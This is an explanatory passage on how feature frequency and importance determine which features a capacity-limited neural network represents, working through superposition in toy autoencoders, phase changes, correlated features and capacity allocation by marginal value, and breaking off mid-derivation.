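# How feature frequency and importance decide what a capacity-limited neural network represents

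## Features, frequency, importance and capacity

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training runs the program on examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce this error, called the loss. Engineers fix the number of weights before training starts, and the data often contains more information than those weights can store. On the internet, a great many documents give the capital of France, while perhaps only one gives the birthday of some minor official. When a network can't store everything in its data, which parts does it represent?

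Roughly, a neural network with limited capacity represents the features that occur often and those whose absence raises the loss most. Most of the terms needed to make this exact come from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of networks small enough to inspect completely.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as a picture containing a floppy ear or a word referring to Martin Luther King. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were not fully satisfied with any of them. "Any function of the input" is too broad because it includes mixtures such as cat-plus-car. "Any property that people can understand" is too narrow because a network that predicts how proteins fold may learn chemistry that nobody has yet described. Their working definition was the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network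 would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, but it is useful here because it lets us define what a small network leaves out as the features that a large enough network would have.

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, the activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. To *represent* a feature, a network usually gives it a direction. When the feature is present, the point moves along that direction, and it moves further the stronger the feature is. For example, some language systems assign vectors to words, and subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", which suggests a direction for gender. A dropped feature has no direction, so its presence doesn't move the point. This account is a hypothesis with a good deal of support, but it has exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural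 Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites quantities that language models encode along curves.

The *frequency* of a feature, written p, is the probability that it is active in a random training example. For a fact, p is the probability that a random example calls for it. Sparsity is 1 − p. *Importance*, written I, is the weight that errors on the feature carry in the loss, apart from how often the feature occurs. In small experiments, researchers set I by hand as a multiplier on the squared error. In a real network, the task determines it. For example, a detector for floppy ears is important for telling dog breeds apart because it removes a lot of error. Importance in this sense need not match what people care about. An error in a warning about a rare drug interaction may matter enormously to a patient but add little to the loss.

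### What a dropped feature costs

Elhage and colleagues used features that are absent, with the value 0, with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, a feature's value x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network has to reproduce this value, and the penalty is the feature's importance, I, times the squared difference between the true value and the output.

Suppose the network has dropped the feature and always outputs 0. When the feature is absent there is no error. When it is present the squared error is x², which averages 1/3 over the range from 0 to 1. Presence has probability p, so the expected cost is

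I · p/3.

A network can do better than this without any information about the feature. Its output stage has an adjustable offset, the bias, which can supply some constant c on every input. The expected cost is then I(c² − pc + p/3). This is lowest at c = p/2, the feature's mean, where it comes to

I(p/3 − p²/4),

or importance times variance. Trained networks do behave this way. Elhage and colleagues found a bias of zero for features that their small network passed through, and a bias equal to the expected value for those it did not represent. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, derive the general version, in which the mean square of the active values takes the place of 1/3 and their squared mean takes the place of 1/4. (Their own features run from 0 to 2, which multiplies every cost by four.)

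Shi and colleagues score how well a decoder recovers a feature as one minus the ratio of the decoder's error to the feature's variance. Perfect recovery scores 1. If the decoder can only guess the mean, its error equals the variance, so it scores 0 and the feature counts as absent.

In the second formula, the loss rises with frequency until p = 2/3, where it equals I/9, and then falls to I/12 at p = 1. It falls because a feature that is nearly always present can be predicted fairly well with a constant guess. At p = 1, the remaining loss comes only from variation in the feature's strength. For a feature that is either on or off, the variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 1/2 and is zero when the feature is always on.

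Here are four invented features, with the cost of dropping each.

| Feature | Frequency p | Importance I | Best constant output | Cost if output is 0 | Cost at best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.098 |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| D | 0.01 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.067 | 0.066 |

If the network could only output 0 for a dropped feature, A would be the first feature to represent. When the bias can supply the mean instead, B takes priority, although A occurs almost twice as often. D is the rarest of the four, but dropping it increases the loss about four times as much as dropping C, because errors on D are weighted twenty times as heavily.

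The two formulas almost agree for rare features, because guessing the mean removes only a fraction 3p/4 of the loss. That fraction is under one per cent for D and two thirds for A. So for rare features only the product of frequency and importance matters, and a feature that is half as common but twice as important adds about the same loss if dropped. Most features of real data are probably rare. For example, most places in an image do not contain a dog's head, and most words do not refer to any particular person.

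### Width and storage

These drawbacks would not matter if the network had the capacity to represent every feature. But "capacity" is ambiguous, and Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that come up in discussions of it. Much of what follows depends on the difference between limits on width and limits on storage.

*Width capacity* is the number of dimensions available to represent the features active on one input. For example, a layer might be able to pass on only one number when there are two independent on-or-off features, each present on a tenth of inputs. If the number represents only the first feature, the network outputs "absent" for the second every time and is wrong on a tenth of inputs. Representing only the second feature moves the error to the first. The two features can also share the dimension, which researchers call superposition. With a suitable output stage, the network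 then makes errors only when both features are present, which happens on one input in a hundred. Rare features are easier to accommodate because they seldom interfere with others.

*Storage capacity* is the number of bits about the world that a network's weights can hold. If a question has 1,024 equally likely answers, the weights must store log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits for the network to answer it correctly. The question requires the same 10 bits whether it appears in every batch of training data or only once in the whole of it.

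*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses a counting argument to limit how many facts a network can store. A network with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) different settings. K questions with V possible answers each give V^K possible sets of facts. To be able to store any of these sets, the network needs at least one setting for each, so bW must be at least K · log₂ V, regardless of how often each question occurs.

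The amount a network must store for a fact depends on how unpredictable the answer is. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to specify. A university was one of 300, which takes about 8. The city where a person worked added no bits, because the employer determined it. The freely varying attributes total about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

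Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, so a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 14 billion bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family models. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, until they reproduced every fact in a synthetic dataset. The number of bits stored per parameter rose with the number of facts, then levelled off between 2.04 and 2.19. The exact limit appears to depend on the data and the method, but what matters for neglect is that a limit exists and scales with the number of parameters.

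Allen-Zhu and Li found only about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. Those models were undertrained, so the shortfall reflects how much repetition learning needs and doesn't show that a rare fact takes up twice the space. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 repetitions and also tested facts of very unequal frequency. In their largest such dataset, the most common fact appeared 12,480 times as often as the rarest. The width needed to learn every fact grew in much the same way as it did when all facts were equally common. Because they required perfect recall, their experiment provides evidence about what a network needs to store a rare fact, but doesn't show which facts a smaller network would lose.

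The same experiments show that the two limits can be far apart, since a network can have ample width for any one input and still run out of room to store facts. A single layer with a width of about 19 was enough for 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, because each query named one entity and one relation, so very little had to be active at once. But the facts amounted to roughly 700,000 bits, and the network had about 320,000 parameters, 99 per cent of them in the table that keeps a row of numbers for every entity and relation.

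The number of bits a network can hold depends on both its width and how finely it can distinguish values. A dimension that runs from −1 to 1 and is readable in steps of 0.01 has 201 distinguishable values, or a little under 8 bits, and finer steps would give more.

Under either limit, keeping one thing can mean losing another. *Rational neglect* is leaving something out because, under a fixed limit, including it would lose more elsewhere than it gains. The hypothesis is that networks short of capacity drop rare features for this reason, much as busy people ignore some information in economists' theories of rational inattention. If so, a network with more capacity should represent the missing features, and a feature that stays missing despite spare capacity needs another explanation.

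### Power laws and the long tail

How much a network loses by neglecting rare things depends on how many rare things there are. In language there are a great many.

In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. The second word is about half as common as the first, and the third is somewhat more than a third as common. These counts roughly follow a *power law*, in which frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α for some fixed exponent α. According to *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, α is close to one for words, and the pattern recurs across languages, styles and periods. The case α = 1 is called Zipf's law, after the linguist George Zipf. Real texts depart from it, especially among very common and very rare words.

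Frequencies that fall this slowly leave a *long tail* of rare items that together make up a substantial share of the whole. Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016) explain in *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* that a word picked at random from a text is about as likely to be rare as common, because there are so many different rare words. They trace this partly to grammar. There are only a few conjunctions, and they fit into sentences about anything, while there are many nouns, and a noun like "ream" fits only into the few sentences about reams. Much of the specific content of language is therefore in the tail.

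If a language has 100,000 words whose frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, the 100 most common words account for about 43 per cent of all occurrences. The 99,000 words below rank 1,000 together account for about 38 per cent, although each makes up less than one in 12,000 occurrences.

The share of occurrences that comes from rare items depends strongly on the exponent α. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports an α of about 1.23 for the frequencies of 65,026 scholarly concepts, with values from about 1 in broad fields to between 3 and 4 in niche topics. With the same 100,000 items, those ranked below 1,000 account for 38 per cent of occurrences when α = 1, but only about 12.5 per cent when α = 1.23.

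Ignoring a long tail of rare features adds a lot to the loss, even though each feature adds little. Dropping one feature with p = 0.001 and I = 1 adds about 0.00033. Dropping a thousand of them adds about 0.33, three times the most that any single feature of that importance can add.

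## How a small autoencoder keeps, shares or drops a feature

Since a thousand rare features can add up to a real loss, a network gains if it can fit at least some of them into the dimensions it has. Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough for them to watch this happen. It is an autoencoder, meaning that it has to reproduce its own input after passing it through a narrower layer. The input x is a list of n feature values, and the narrow layer h has only m dimensions, with m smaller than n:

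h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature has its own column in the matrix W, written Wᵢ, which is its direction in the narrow layer. The transpose Wᵀ uses the same directions to read the features out again. After adding the bias b, the network applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns every negative output into zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

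the squared error on each feature multiplied by its importance.

The product WᵀW shows what became of each feature. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the features' directions, which are usually close to 1 for a feature the network kept and close to 0 for one it dropped. The other entries are the overlaps Wⱼ·Wᵢ, which give the interference between features, or how much of feature i leaks into the output for feature j. Perpendicular directions have no overlap, but m dimensions have room for only m of them, so a network that represents more than m features must have some interference.

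### Twenty features in five dimensions

In their first full experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network 20 features and 5 dimensions. All the features were equally frequent, but each was 30 per cent less important than the one before (Iᵢ = 0.7^i). The five most important features therefore had about 83 per cent of the total importance.

A linear version of the network, without the ReLU, gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was present on every input, but it began to store more than five as the features became sparser. At first it added less important features in *antipodal* pairs, represented in exactly opposite directions, while the most important features kept their own dimensions. With sparser features still, the most important ones also began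 to share dimensions, until every represented feature overlapped with others. A larger run, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, showed much the same pattern.

A smaller example, with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, shows the same progression. When features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it kept the four most important as two antipodal pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. So how often features occur can determine whether the network keeps a given feature, even if its importance and the number of dimensions stay the same.

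### Why sharing needs the ReLU

Sparsity made no difference to the linear network, and it is worth seeing why. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to write its loss, roughly, as

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The first sum is called *feature benefit* because it shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the interference. Suppose feature 1 fills the only dimension, and we give feature 2 a short vector along the same line, with squared length c. For small c, the first sum falls by about 2I₂c and the second rises by (I₁ + I₂)c. The loss therefore changes by about (I₁ − I₂)c, which is an increase whenever feature 1 is more important. If the two features are equally important, sharing the dimension leaves the loss about the same.

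In a linear network, making features rarer doesn't make sharing a dimension worthwhile, because a single active feature is enough to cause an error. Without the ReLU, the antipodal pair W = [1, −1] outputs −x₂ for feature 1 whenever feature 2 is active alone with value x₂, although the correct output is 0. Making feature 2 half as common halves the expected loss from these errors, but it also halves the gain from representing feature 2. For features with importances I₁ and I₂, each active with probability p and uniform between 0 and 1 when active, the linear pair has an expected loss of p(I₁ + I₂)/3, while dropping feature 2 gives a loss of only I₂p/3.

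The ReLU removes exactly this error. An output of −x₂ becomes 0, which is correct, and so the pair makes no mistakes at all on inputs where only one of its features is present. When only one feature is active, with value 1, the loss for the ReLU network is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²,

and every negative overlap drops out of the second sum. A slightly negative bias also cancels small positive overlaps, although it weakens the true signal a little. Inputs with one active feature dominate the loss when features are rare, so these savings are large.

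Shi and colleagues calculate how much of each feature's variance a decoder can recover when two independent on-or-off features are stored as an antipodal pair. The best linear decoder recovers half, no matter how rare the features are, because the single number h mixes two equally variable quantities. A ReLU decoder recovers a share of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 99 per cent when p = 0.01. A researcher using a linear probe could therefore score a feature poorly even though the network can recover it almost perfectly.

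### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features and one dimension to find the boundaries between keeping, sharing and dropping a feature. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the sparsity of both together. For each combination of importance and sparsity, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram has three regions: one where the network drops the second feature, one where the two features share the dimension, and one where the dimension represents only the second feature.

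They compared this map with a calculation of the loss for three settings of the weights: [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1]. The calculation is short if we leave out the bias. With W = [1, 0] the network drops feature 2, which costs

I₂·p/3.

With W = [1, −1] there is no error unless both features are present, which has probability p². In that case the layer receives only the difference x₁ − x₂. Suppose x₁ is the larger. The first output is x₁ − x₂, too low by x₂, and the second is 0, also too low by x₂. Either way round, both outputs miss by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, so the pair costs

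p²(I₁ + I₂)/6.

Sharing therefore beats dropping feature 2 when

p < 2I₂/(I₁ + I₂).

If I₁ = 1 and I₂ = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.18. The less important feature therefore shares the dimension when each feature is present on 10 per cent of inputs, and the network drops it when each is present on 30 per cent. If the features are equally important, the threshold is 1, so without a bias, sharing always beats dropping.

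These losses are smooth functions of p, but the arrangement with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two of the loss curves cross. Near such a crossing, a small change in p can switch a feature from shared to dropped. Physicists call this a first-order phase change.

Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, solved the bias-free case exactly, without limiting the weights to three settings, and published the result as a comment alongside Elhage and colleagues. He found a further arrangement, which he called the "confused feature" regime, where both weights are close to 1/√2 and point the same way. Each output is then the average of the two feature values. Each misses by half the difference between them, and the total cost is

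(I₁ + I₂)(p/6 − p²/8).

At equal importance, this arrangement has a lower loss than the antipodal pair when p is above 4/7 (about 0.57). If the antipodal weights can lengthen slightly, as they do at the true minimum, the threshold rises to about 0.58. The table gives the loss of each arrangement at three frequencies, with I₁ = 1.

| I₂ | p | Drop feature 2 | Antipodal pair | Aligned pair | Cheapest |
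|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.031 | Antipodal |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 | Antipodal |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.213 | 0.107 | Aligned |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 | 0.017 | Antipodal |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.057 | Drop |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.027 | 0.117 | 0.059 | Drop |

Representing two unrelated features in the same direction can help when both are present most of the time. The value of one then roughly approximates the average value of the other, and a network without a bias has no better way to supply that average. Adding a bias removes most of this benefit. When both features have importance I, aligning them gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4), exactly the same as dropping one feature and letting the bias output its mean.

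The bias also lowers the loss from dropping a feature relative to the loss from the antipodal pair. If the bias supplies the dropped feature's mean and we leave the pair unchanged, sharing gives a lower loss only when p is below 4I₂/(2I₁ + 5I₂). For I₂ = 0.1, the threshold falls only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.16, but at equal importance it falls from 1 to 4/7. The bias therefore changes the outcome mainly for common features.

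McGrath also found that the best weights change gradually between dropping and sharing a feature as sparsity changes, which explains the blurred area where those regions of the map meet. The switch between the antipodal and aligned pairs appears to be a jump. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the loss has two separate minima, and training can settle in the worse one. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the maps and reported that they look quite different when the ReLU is replaced with other activation functions. The threshold of 0.18 is therefore specific to this network and this distribution of values. The balance between a gain proportional to p and interference proportional to p² is more general, and Guo and colleagues use it to show that, when features are independent and rare, adding one antipodal partner always improves on a network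 that shares no dimensions.

With three features in two dimensions, the network must also choose which features share a dimension. Elhage and colleagues varied the importance r of one feature relative to two others, whose importance we can set to 1. The same arithmetic gives a loss of p²(1 + r)/6 for pairing the varied feature with one of the others, and p²/3 for pairing the two others. When r is above 1, the second loss is lower because the interference falls on the less important features. The varied feature then gets its own dimension, and the two others lose some accuracy by sharing. When r is below 1, the varied feature shares a dimension if p is below 2r/(1 + r), and otherwise the network drops it.

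### When one feature is more common than the other

Both features had the same frequency in the calculations so far, which hides two effects of frequency. A common feature is worth more to represent because dropping it causes an error more often. It also interferes more with any feature that shares its dimension, because the two are present together more often.

Let the frequencies be p₁ and p₂, again without a bias. Dropping feature 2 now costs I₂p₂/3, and the antipodal pair costs p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6. Sharing wins when

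p₁ < 2I₂/(I₁ + I₂).

The frequency of feature 2 cancels out when we compare sharing with dropping it. Dropping feature 2 adds loss only when that feature is present, and so does interference between the two features, so both losses are proportional to p₂. Of the two frequencies, only p₁ affects the comparison. With I₁ = 1, I₂ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.3, sharing produces 1.65 times as much loss as dropping feature 2, whether feature 2 is present in a third of inputs or one in a thousand. With p₁ = 0.1, sharing produces only 0.55 times as much, again for any p₂.

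The network can therefore keep an extremely rare feature if that feature's partner is also fairly rare or not much more important. Rarity also makes the feature a good partner, because the network can keep feature 1 as well only if p₂ is below 2I₁/(I₁ + I₂), and a rare feature 2 easily meets this condition. If the two cannot share, the network drops the one with the smaller product of importance and frequency.

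The cancellation holds because an antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are present. Other arrangements cause interference even when only one feature is present, and in those arrangements a feature's own frequency does decide whether the autoencoder keeps, shares or drops it.

### A pentagon that stretches and then breaks

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five equally important features in two dimensions. When each feature was present on 5 per cent of inputs, the directions formed a regular pentagon. They then changed the frequency of one feature. The other directions moved away from that feature's direction as it became more common and towards it as it became rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others (present on about 2 per cent of inputs), two antipodal pairs replaced the pentagon, and the fifth feature had no direction.

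When five features form a regular pentagon, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, so at full length their overlap is cos 72°, or about 0.31. A ReLU doesn't remove positive interference, so every time one feature is present, its two neighbours receive a false signal, which a negative bias can only partly suppress. If the network drops the fifth feature, the other four can form two perpendicular antipodal pairs, and they then interfere only when both members of a pair are present together. The interference added by keeping the fifth feature arises mostly when the other four occur, so it barely falls as the fifth gets rarer. The benefit of keeping the fifth feature falls in proportion to its frequency, and at some point it no longer outweighs the added interference.

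This is a small and fairly clean example of a network dropping a feature because of limited width. The feature was as important as the others and the network had a way to represent it, but doing so would have raised the loss on the other features by more than it lowered the loss on this one. Elhage and colleagues plotted the loss of both arrangements and confirmed that the pentagon has the lower loss on one side of the threshold and the two pairs on the other. Training tends to get stuck in one arrangement after the other has become better, so they had to train each network several times and keep the result with the lowest loss.

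Guo and colleagues found an effect in the same direction at a larger scale when they trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features of unequal frequency. When width was limited, more frequent features were more likely to be represented. Among the represented features, the more frequent ones occupied more of the available space and received less interference.

### A contrary result

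*Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models* (Jain, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a result that looks like the opposite. Jain used the same network, with five features in two dimensions, and gave the features different frequencies. He trained each version from eight random starting points, and no version ever represented all five features. When importance fell along with frequency, the common and important features got dedicated dimensions, as one would expect. But when all five were equally important, the few most common features had no direction, and the rarer ones shared the space. Jain says that he expected otherwise and has no clear intuition for this result.

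Two commenters on the post offer explanations. Jake Ward suggests that a feature present on almost every input ends up in the bias, so the network predicts it every time. The other suggests that common features take up so much room that leaving one out makes space for several rarer ones. A third possibility is that training failed to find the best arrangement.

Ward's explanation fits the earlier comparison of features A and B, with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.5, where the bias made the loss from dropping A, the more common feature, slightly lower than the loss from dropping B. Dropping A is also better than having the two share a single dimension, since an antipodal pair gives a loss of 0.15, against 0.098 for dropping A.

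Crowding can also lead a network to drop a common feature in favor of rarer ones. Suppose the network has one dimension for three equally important features, with frequencies of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and that the bias supplies the mean of any dropped feature. Considered individually, the common feature adds the most loss when dropped, at 0.098 against 0.078 for either of the others. But if the network drops it, the two rarer features can share the dimension with a loss of 0.03, for a total of about 0.128. If the network keeps the common feature, the lowest loss it can reach is 0.155, by dropping both of the others.

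Without a bias, though, this reverses. Dropping the common feature and pairing the other two then costs 0.33, while pairing the common feature with one of the others costs only 0.19. In general, call the frequencies p₁, p₂ and p₃, from most to least common. With a bias, pairing the two rarer features beats pairing the two more common ones when

p₁ + p₃ > 4(1 − p₂)/3.

If p₂ is close to zero, the condition is p₁ + p₃ > 4/3, which is the condition for the most common feature to have less variance than the rarest. Crowding contributes because a larger p₂ lowers the threshold for p₁ + p₃. But the condition can't hold if all three frequencies are below 0.4, so in this three-feature case both explanations require features that are present on a large share of inputs.

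Jain doesn't state the frequencies he used, so the cause of his result remains unclear. If his most common features were present on most inputs, lower variance and crowding probably explain it. That would also fit his remark that the effect disappeared when importance varied, at least in the version where the most common features were also the most important. If all his features were fairly rare, failed optimisation is more likely. The pattern appeared from nearly all of his starting points, which counts against a few unlucky runs, but training could still reach the same inferior arrangement each time. Comparing the loss with that of a network forced to keep the common features would show whether optimisation had failed.

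The result is consistent with the pentagon experiment, where features were present on only about 5 per cent of inputs and dropping a more common feature increases the loss more. "Networks keep the most frequent features" is a good rule for rare features, but it is unreliable when features are nearly always present.

### Features that occur together

All of these calculations assume that features occur independently, but features in real data often don't. In an image of an animal, for example, fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together, and features of buildings tend to be absent.

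Two features that are never present at the same time can share one dimension without error if the network represents them in opposite directions. Such an antipodal pair causes errors only when both features are present. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks do arrange these features this way.

Features that always occur together are the worst case for an antipodal pair. If they share a dimension this way and their strengths vary independently, the expected loss at importance 1 is p/3, the same as if the network dropped one feature and output 0 for it. Elhage and colleagues found that networks give such features perpendicular directions when there is room. With less room, the directions lie side by side, and with even less, they merge into one direction that represents the sum of the features.

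When two features merge, each output is the average of their strengths, and the total loss is p/12, a quarter of the loss from dropping either feature. The output still shows that the pair is present and roughly how strongly, but not which feature is stronger. In a run with three such pairs in two dimensions, all six features had their own directions when each pair was present on 5 per cent of inputs or fewer. One pair had merged at frequencies between 5 and 15 per cent, two between 15 and 20 per cent, and all three between 25 and 50 per cent. Correlation therefore adds an outcome between sharing and dropping, in which the network keeps one coarser feature in place of two finer ones.

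Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that interference between correlated features can help. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, so the features were known in advance but their correlations came from actual writing. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the names of the months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" pointing the same way as "December". When "December" appears in a passage, some of its signal leaks into the output for "Christmas". This leak, which the calculations above would count as an error, is a reasonable guess here because the two words often appear together.

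If features are so strongly correlated that the data vary in only m independent ways, one for each hidden dimension, the best linear network reconstructs every feature exactly, even though many directions are shorter than 1. If a feature's direction has a squared length of 0.4, its own signal supplies 40 per cent of the output and leaks from correlated features supply the other 60 per cent. Real text only approximates this case, and a ReLU still has to suppress false alarms. Even so, a short direction is weaker evidence that the network neglects a feature than it would be if the features were independent. A rare word that tends to appear with particular common words may be partly recoverable from them, while an equally rare word with no such pattern has to rely on its own direction.

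Prieto and colleagues found that networks used this strategy most when they had the fewest dimensions. Words clustered clearly by meaning in a network with 200 dimensions, but more weakly in one with 800 unless training penalised large weights. Given twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, the ReLU network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in antipodal pairs when it had six or more. Elhage and colleagues had seen correlated features merge when dimensions were scarce, but their features were correlated only in pairs, with no wider pattern for a network to use.

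### Importance that depends on context

A feature's importance can also vary from one input to the next. Suppose a network reads medical notes and contracts in equal numbers. The negation feature matters only in the notes and the dates feature only in the contracts, but each occurs equally often in both kinds of document. Although the two features never matter at the same time, they can occur together, so sharing a dimension could cause interference that wouldn't arise between features that never occur together.

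Two features that share a dimension can still interfere when only one of them matters for a given input. If a feature's importance is independent of the feature values, its expected loss is its average importance times its average squared error. Two features that each matter half the time therefore give the same expected loss as two features with a constant importance of 1/2. The expected loss is p²/6 for an antipodal pair and p/6 for dropping one feature, half the values in the earlier calculation. For example, when a medical note contains both a negation and a date, the date corrupts the signal for the negation even if only the negation is needed.

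The pair would add no error if the date feature were never active in medical notes and the negation feature were never active in contracts. A larger network might arrange this by first detecting the type of document and then representing "negation in a medical note" and "date in a contract", two features that never occur together. Detecting the type would take some capacity, and the type would have to be recognisable from the input. The small autoencoder has no stage for this detection.

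The autoencoder is simpler than a real network in several ways. The experimenter supplies its features and sets their importance by hand, and its only task is to copy the features. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They guess that superposition carries over, along with the split between neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They are much less certain about the pentagons and other shapes, and about how these develop during training.

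## How capacity is divided by marginal value

We could find the best arrangement of two or three features by comparing the loss of each candidate, but twenty features in five dimensions have far too many candidates to compare. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the width of a layer as a fixed amount of capacity to divide among the features. Each feature receives some fraction of a dimension, and the best division is the one with the lowest loss.

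### Fractions of a dimension

They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction, as before. The denominator adds up the squared overlaps between feature i and every feature, including itself. If no other direction overlaps with Wᵢ, then Cᵢ = 1 and the feature has a dedicated dimension. Two features in an antipodal pair of equal length have 1/2 each, and the five features of a regular pentagon have 2/5 each. A pair can also divide its dimension unevenly. If one of the two directions is half as long as the other, the capacities are 0.8 and 0.2. A dropped feature has Cᵢ = 0.

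The capacities add up to at most the width m. When features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between feature i and its linear readout, before any bias or ReLU. A layer that passes on m numbers can carry at most m features' worth of variance to linear readouts, however it mixes the features. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. The denominator of Cᵢ equals WᵢᵀFWᵢ, where F = WWᵀ, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Cᵢ ≤ WᵢᵀF⁺Wᵢ, where F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of F. Summed over all features, the right-hand side equals the number of independent directions in W, which is at most m.

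The total capacity can be lower than m if the directions are badly placed. If two features are at right angles in a plane and a third is halfway between them, their capacities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, which total 1.83. Spacing the three features 120 degrees apart raises the total to 2. Trained toy networks seem to lose very little capacity this way. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 autoencoders with 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and the capacities added up to nearly the number of dimensions throughout.

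### The marginal value rule

Let L(C₁, …, Cₙ) be the lowest loss the network can reach with a given set of capacities, once everything else about the weights is as good as possible. The problem is to

minimise L, subject to 0 ≤ Cᵢ ≤ 1 and ΣCᵢ ≤ m.

The marginal value of a feature is −∂L/∂Cᵢ, the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gets more capacity. If one feature has a higher marginal value than another, moving a little capacity to it lowers the loss. At the minimum no such move is left, so there must be a single number λ, the shadow price, that separates three cases:

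- A dropped feature has a marginal value of at most λ, even at zero capacity.
- A feature with a fraction of a dimension has a marginal value of exactly λ.
- A feature with a dedicated dimension has a marginal value of at least λ, even at full capacity.

The shadow price is also roughly what extra width would be worth.

This argument assumes only that more capacity for a feature never raises the loss, and that each division of capacity that the limits allow can be achieved by some weight matrix. Scherlis and colleagues prove the second assumption for Cᵢ. They also point out that the argument doesn't depend on the exact definition of capacity, which is why the same rule can describe stored facts and, in economics, limited attention.

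Whether features share a dimension depends on how the marginal value of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. Suppose two identical features split one dimension evenly, and a little capacity moves from one to the other. With diminishing returns, the feature that gained capacity now has the lower marginal value, so moving the capacity back reduces the loss and the even split is stable. With increasing returns, the feature that gained capacity has the higher marginal value, so giving it more keeps reducing the loss until it has the whole dimension. The even split is then the worst way to divide the dimension, even though the two marginal values are equal there.

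### A model with an exact answer

To find out which kind of returns a network has, Scherlis and colleagues use a model simpler to analyse than the autoencoder. It has to compute a single number from the features,

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²,

and its output is ‖Wx‖² + b, the sum of the squared activations of m neurons plus a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Scherlis and colleagues call vᵢ the importance of feature i, but here it is a coefficient in the target and not a multiplier on the error. The loss from dropping a feature is therefore proportional to vᵢ².

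The other quantity that matters is the *kurtosis* k, the average of xᵢ⁴. It measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare large values, and it is 3 for a bell curve. A feature that is present with probability p, and uniformly distributed around zero when present, has k = 9/(5p). This gives 1.8 for a feature that is always present and 9 for one present on a fifth of inputs.

Writing aᵢ for the squared length of Wᵢ, the expected loss is

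L = (k − 1)Σᵢ(aᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2Σᵢaᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1).

The first sum is the error from giving xᵢ² the wrong weight. The second is interference, which arises because squaring a mixture of features produces products such as x₁x₂ that are not in the target. Unusually, the interference depends on the other features only through Cᵢ. If we choose the best length for each capacity, the marginal value of feature i is

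2[(k − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (k − 3)Cᵢ)]².

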